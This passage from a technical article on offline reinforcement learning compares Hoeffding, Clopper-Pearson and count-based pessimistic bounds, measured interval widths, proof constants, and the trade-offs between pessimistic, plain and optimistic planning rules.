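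If B is worth 0.6, its lower bound cannot be false, because the highest possible estimate is 1, and subtracting the penalty of 0.547 leaves 0.453, which is below 0.6.

Simulations support this. Hoeffding regions never gave a false bound in Petrik and Russel's tests. The single-action test used 200 data sets of each size, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate there. Methods without a guarantee can fail far more often than their stated error rates, as the normal interval did in Budde and colleagues' simulations.

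Simulators satisfy the assumptions of independent trials and fixed transition probabilities by construction, so these low failure rates are weak evidence of how often the bounds would fail on real records, which may violate those assumptions.

### Measured widths in complete models

Meggendorfer and colleagues also measured the width of the value intervals in complete models when they compared their improved method with the baseline of equally budgeted Hoeffding intervals. They sampled each model uniformly and gave the improved method a growing share of the data until its interval was at least as narrow as the baseline's. The table covers all nine combinations of model and goal.

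The last column shows the saving they had calculated for the worst case, in which every relevant transition must reach a given precision.

| Model and goal | Interval width | Baseline samples | Improved samples | Measured saving | Worst-case saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 0.338 | 5,520 | 754 | 7 times | 2.2 times |
| Shared network channel | 0.111 | 9,240 | 637 | 15 times | 56 times |
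| FireWire, deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 | 2 times | 101 times |
| Mars rover | 0.556 | 77,400 | 41,662 | 2 times | 5.1 times |
| Pac-Man | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 | 16 times | 122 times |
| Wireless network, collisions | 0.724 | 79,680 | 5,859 | 14 times | 3.9 times |
| Wireless network, deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 | 14 times | 5.1 times |
| Address assignment | 0.066 | 8,880 | 112 | 79 times | 3.0 times |
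| Address assignment, deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 | 134 times | 47 times |

The narrowest interval is precise enough for most purposes, while the widest is almost uninformative. In seven of the nine cases, the baseline had exactly 30 samples for each transition in the model, yet the widths still ranged from 0.042 to 0.724, so the amount of data per transition doesn't explain the difference. The structure of the model determines how much errors in its transition probabilities affect the value.

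The worst-case calculation predicted the actual saving poorly. It predicted a factor of 101 for FireWire and 3 for address assignment, but the measured factors were about 2 and 79. In the two address-assignment cases, the improved method needed fewer samples than the model has transitions. This is possible only because many transitions don't affect the goal or can be merged with others.

The measured savings may be slightly too high, because the researchers stopped at the first subset that gave a narrow enough interval, and a lucky subset could end the search early. Uniform sampling also uses trials on parts of the model that hardly matter, and Kueffner and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that targeted sampling needs far fewer trials.

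### Where the slack comes from

A chain of ten actions shows how the sources of slack add up. Suppose a policy reaches its goal only if all ten actions succeed, and each action succeeded in 180 of 200 independent trials. The table gives several lower limits on the probability that all ten succeed, with a total error budget of 0.05 where one applies.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate with no allowance for error | 0.349 |
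| One 95% limit for the whole product, by a normal approximation | 0.31 |
| A 95% Clopper-Pearson limit for each action, multiplied together | 0.22 |
| The same, with the 5% error budget divided among the ten actions | 0.16 |
| Hoeffding limits with the divided budget | 0.09 |

The step from 0.349 to 0.31 reflects real uncertainty about the product. Most of the remaining gap comes from the method.

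The largest absolute drop, from 0.31 to 0.22, comes from choosing the worst case separately for each action. Errors in ten independent estimates partly cancel, so the uncertainty in the logarithm of the product grows with the square root of the number of steps. Setting every action to its lower limit removes this cancellation, so the shortfall in the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of steps.

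Dividing the budget lowers the product from 0.22 to 0.16. Without the division, the probability that all ten limits are correct is only 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the usual argument doesn't show that the product is a valid 95% bound. Using Hoeffding's formula then nearly halves the bound.

If the true success probabilities are all 0.9, the fully justified Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.16 is very safe. Such a bound would be false only if the logarithm of the estimated product were too high by about ten standard deviations. The actual confidence is therefore close to 100%, rather than the requested 95%, but the bound is less than half the estimate.

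### Loose bounds and good choices

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, measured the tightness of their bounds and the quality of the policies chosen with them. They study what would have happened in a recorded run if the agent had acted differently. Transition probabilities alone don't determine this, because causal models with the same probabilities can imply different counterfactual outcomes. Their bounds therefore allow for every compatible causal model as well as for sampling error.

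They built interval MDPs from Clopper-Pearson limits at an overall confidence level of 90%, with the possible successor states known. In a grid world where the evaluated policy has a value of 333, they averaged the bounds over 100 recorded runs.

| Simulated paths | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Lower bound lost to sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 21 |
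| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 8 |
| True probabilities known | 249 | 387 | 0 |

The part due to sampling error falls by about a factor of three when the data increase tenfold, as the square-root rule predicts. The remaining 84 points, from 249 to 333, are due to causal uncertainty, which more paths cannot remove. The intervals around these averages contain 333, but averages don't show how often an individual interval fails.

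In a separate test, the researchers used 100,000 paths to choose policies and scored each policy by its worst-case value under the true transition probabilities. In the same grid world, policies chosen from the learned intervals scored 283, the same as policies chosen using the true probabilities. The scores were also close in a second grid world (−21.9 with learned intervals and −21.1 with true probabilities) and in a frozen-lake problem (34.6 and 34.7). In an aircraft problem they were −24.6 and −11.1, with a standard deviation across runs of more than 300.

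So the looser bounds caused by sampling did little harm to the choices. However, the comparison includes no planner that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so it doesn't show whether caution about the counts improved the policies.

### Constants in proofs and in programs

The guarantee that Li and colleagues proved for VI-LCB is impractical even for a small problem, because its constants are 144 in the penalty and about 3 million (21,000 times 144) in the sample size.

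In an example problem with ten states, γ = 0.9, a clipped coverage coefficient of 2 and δ = 0.05, values can be as high as 10, and the goal is to lose at most 0.2.

1. The main factor, S·C*_clip/((1 − γ)³ε²), is 20/(0.001 × 0.04) = 500,000.
2. Multiplying by 3.024 million gives about 1.5 trillion.
3. The logarithm depends on N itself. Solving for N gives a logarithm of about 39 and a sample of 59 trillion transitions.

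The upper bound is 59 trillion transitions, which would take nearly two years to collect at a million per second. The matching lower bound shows only that about 20 transitions are too few for some problem of this kind. The theorems don't establish whether any number between 20 and 59 trillion is enough.

The penalty constant causes a similar difficulty, because the penalty stays at its cap of 1/(1 − γ) until a pair has more than 288·ℓ trials, where ℓ is the logarithm in the penalty formula. With 10,000 transitions and the same γ and δ, ℓ is 14.5, so the threshold is about 4,200 trials. If the data are spread evenly over 40 pairs, each pair has 250 trials and every action value is zero. Zero is a correct lower bound, but it leaves the planner no basis for choosing between actions. The same happens with A and B. Even at γ = 0.5, the smallest value the theorem covers, A's 200 trials are far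 below the threshold of about 2,600.

Programs therefore use much smaller constants. In Li and colleagues' gambling experiments, replacing the proof's constant of 16 with 0.05 made the main term of the penalty about 18 times smaller and the correction term 320 times smaller. These experiments support mild pessimism as a practical method, but they don't test the theorem's bounds.

Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning a constant by trying several settings means running each resulting policy in the real environment, which a planner with a fixed data set cannot do. The right setting can also be hard to guess, since only a narrow range of penalty constants was useful in Laroche and colleagues' grid.

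The alternative is to estimate each policy's value from the recorded data. Yin and colleagues recommend doing this before using any learned policy, as traders backtest a strategy. But the standard guarantees for these estimates require the behaviour policy to have some chance of visiting every state and of taking every action the new policy uses. The estimates are therefore weakest for the rarely tried actions that pessimism is meant to guard against.

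### The case against pessimism

A pessimistic planner rejects good actions that have too few trials. The loss is easy to calculate in a simplified version of the example. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 and its 200 trials average exactly 0.7. Another action has only five trials, each of which either succeeds or fails. The pessimistic rule subtracts a Hoeffding penalty from each action's estimated value, 0.087 for A and 0.547 for the other action, and the optimistic rule adds the same amounts.

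The plain rule then selects the rare action after four or five successes, and the optimistic rule selects it after two or more. The pessimistic rule never selects it, because even five successes give it a bound of only 0.453, below A's 0.613. The table shows the average loss with one rare action and with ten equally good ones.

| Rare action's true value | Pessimistic, one or ten | Plain, one | Plain, ten | Optimistic, one | Optimistic, ten |
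|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.175 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.107 | 0.189 | 0.399 |

With one rare action, the plain rule loses at most about 0.04 on average, whatever the action's true value, while the pessimistic rule loses 0.3 if the action always succeeds. The plain rule's largest average loss rises to about 0.19 with ten rare actions and about 0.38 with a hundred, while the pessimistic rule's stays at 0.3. Pessimism therefore has the smaller largest average loss only when there are many rarely tried actions, which make the optimizer's curse worse.

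Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied this question for a single choice among k actions with fixed numbers of trials. They considered every rule that picks the action with the highest

observed average + α/√n

where n is the action's number of trials. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the plain rule and a positive α gives an optimistic one.

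For any method, they proved, some problem causes an average loss of at least a constant divided by √n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of trials for any action. They also proved that every rule in their family with |α| ≤ √(2 ln(k/δ)) has an average loss of at most

12 · √(ln(k/δ)/n_min)

for a δ that depends on k and n_min. Apart from constants and logarithms, the two results match, so pessimistic, plain and optimistic rules are all optimal in the worst case. A rule that leans away from a rare action does badly when that action is slightly better than the rest, and a rule that leans towards it does badly when it is slightly worse.

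This criterion is too coarse to distinguish the losses of 0.04 and 0.3 in the example with one rare action, because it counts rules as equal when their worst losses differ only by a constant or logarithmic factor. With two actions, the upper bound does not fall below 1, the largest possible loss, until the rarer action has been tried about 210 times.

Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared the rules on individual problems. According to their bounds, the pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action has many trials. The optimistic rule does well if every action worse than some good action has many trials. The plain rule needs many trials for a good action and for every action worse than it.

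Simulations with 100 actions agreed with this. The pessimistic rule was best when the behaviour policy mostly chose the best action or the tenth-best and tried the others rarely. The optimistic rule was best when the behaviour policy neglected the best action, or the ten best, and tried the rest evenly.

A further theorem shows that no method is close to the best on every problem. For any method, there are problems where its loss exceeds that of some other worst-case-optimal method by an arbitrarily large factor, given enough data. The proof uses two mirrored problems, and a rule that favours the first action does very well on one and poorly on the other.

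The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns the ratio of the losses and not their size. Suppose each of two actions has 100 trials, with normally distributed outcomes of variance 1, so that the actions in the proof are worth 1 and 0. The theorem's formula implies that some method loses at least 388 times as much on one of the problems as a rule that leans by 0.2 in the right direction. But the plain rule picks the wrong action in fewer than one data set in a trillion, so both losses are negligible.

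### Comparing with what the data support

These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' proof that pessimistic value iteration has the best possible rate, because the two results take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and let any action be the best, including one with very few trials. Li and colleagues fix the coverage coefficient, which limits how rare the optimal policy's actions can be in the data.

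The defence of pessimism rests on that second comparison. A planner with a fixed data set can hope to match the best policy that the data cover well, though it can't expect to find an excellent action that the data barely contain. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) show that in certain settings a more conservative Bellman update finds approximately the best policy within the explored part of the state-action space. Their result doesn't assume that the data cover the optimal policy.

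Xiao and colleagues make this defence precise. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when the best action is already known. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials. For the plain and optimistic rules, it can exceed that limit by an arbitrarily large factor.

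This criterion favours pessimism partly by design. It counts large losses less heavily when the best action has few trials, which is when a pessimistic planner loses most. Xiao and colleagues call their result a characterisation of pessimism, and it doesn't show whether a particular planner should accept those losses. A hospital has good reason to accept them if it wants to avoid doing worse than its well-documented treatments. A firm looking for a breakthrough among options it has hardly tried may not, though it would usually do better to run more trials.

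They also offer a rough argument about how often the pessimistic rule has the better loss bound. Suppose a random half of ten actions have unlimited trials and the others have one trial each. The pessimistic rule then has a better bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least 99.6%. With two actions, the probability is only 50%. In simulations, the share of problems where the pessimistic rule was best also approached 100% as the number of actions grew. The argument assumes that an action's number of trials is unrelated to its quality. Experienced doctors or managers probably choose good actions more often than bad ones, which would strengthen the case for pessimism.

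An MDP with several states is closer to the case with many actions, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Buckman and colleagues bound the loss for a planner that subtracts a fraction α of the full penalty, where α now runs from 0 for plain planning to 1 for full pessimism. The bound adds together

- the smallest value, over all policies, of the policy's shortfall from the best plus (1 + α) times its uncertainty
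- (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty of any policy.

If A is best and the uncertainties are 0.096 for A and 0.607 for B, the bound is 0.70 for plain planning and 0.19 for full pessimism. Raising α never makes this bound worse, because no policy's uncertainty exceeds the largest one. Buckman and colleagues say the best α usually lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't follow from their bound, but it may well be true of actual performance, as the table of average losses suggests.

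Their experiments used a small grid with 2,000 recorded transitions and varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal. Plain planning did well when the behaviour policy was random enough to try everything and poorly when it was nearly deterministic, even if that policy was good. Subtracting a count-based penalty gave the best results overall. Copying the behaviour policy worked only when that policy was good.

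A cruder kind of pessimism penalises a policy for departing from the behaviour policy, regardless of the transition counts. This penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so the method may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. With a count-based penalty, the performance lost to pessimism shrinks as the counts grow.

The same researchers tested neural-network versions on four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions each. Pessimistic planning generally combined the strengths of copying the behaviour policy and plain planning. In Freeway, however, it hardly improved on copying, while plain planning was nearly optimal when the behaviour policy mixed good moves with a moderate number of random ones.
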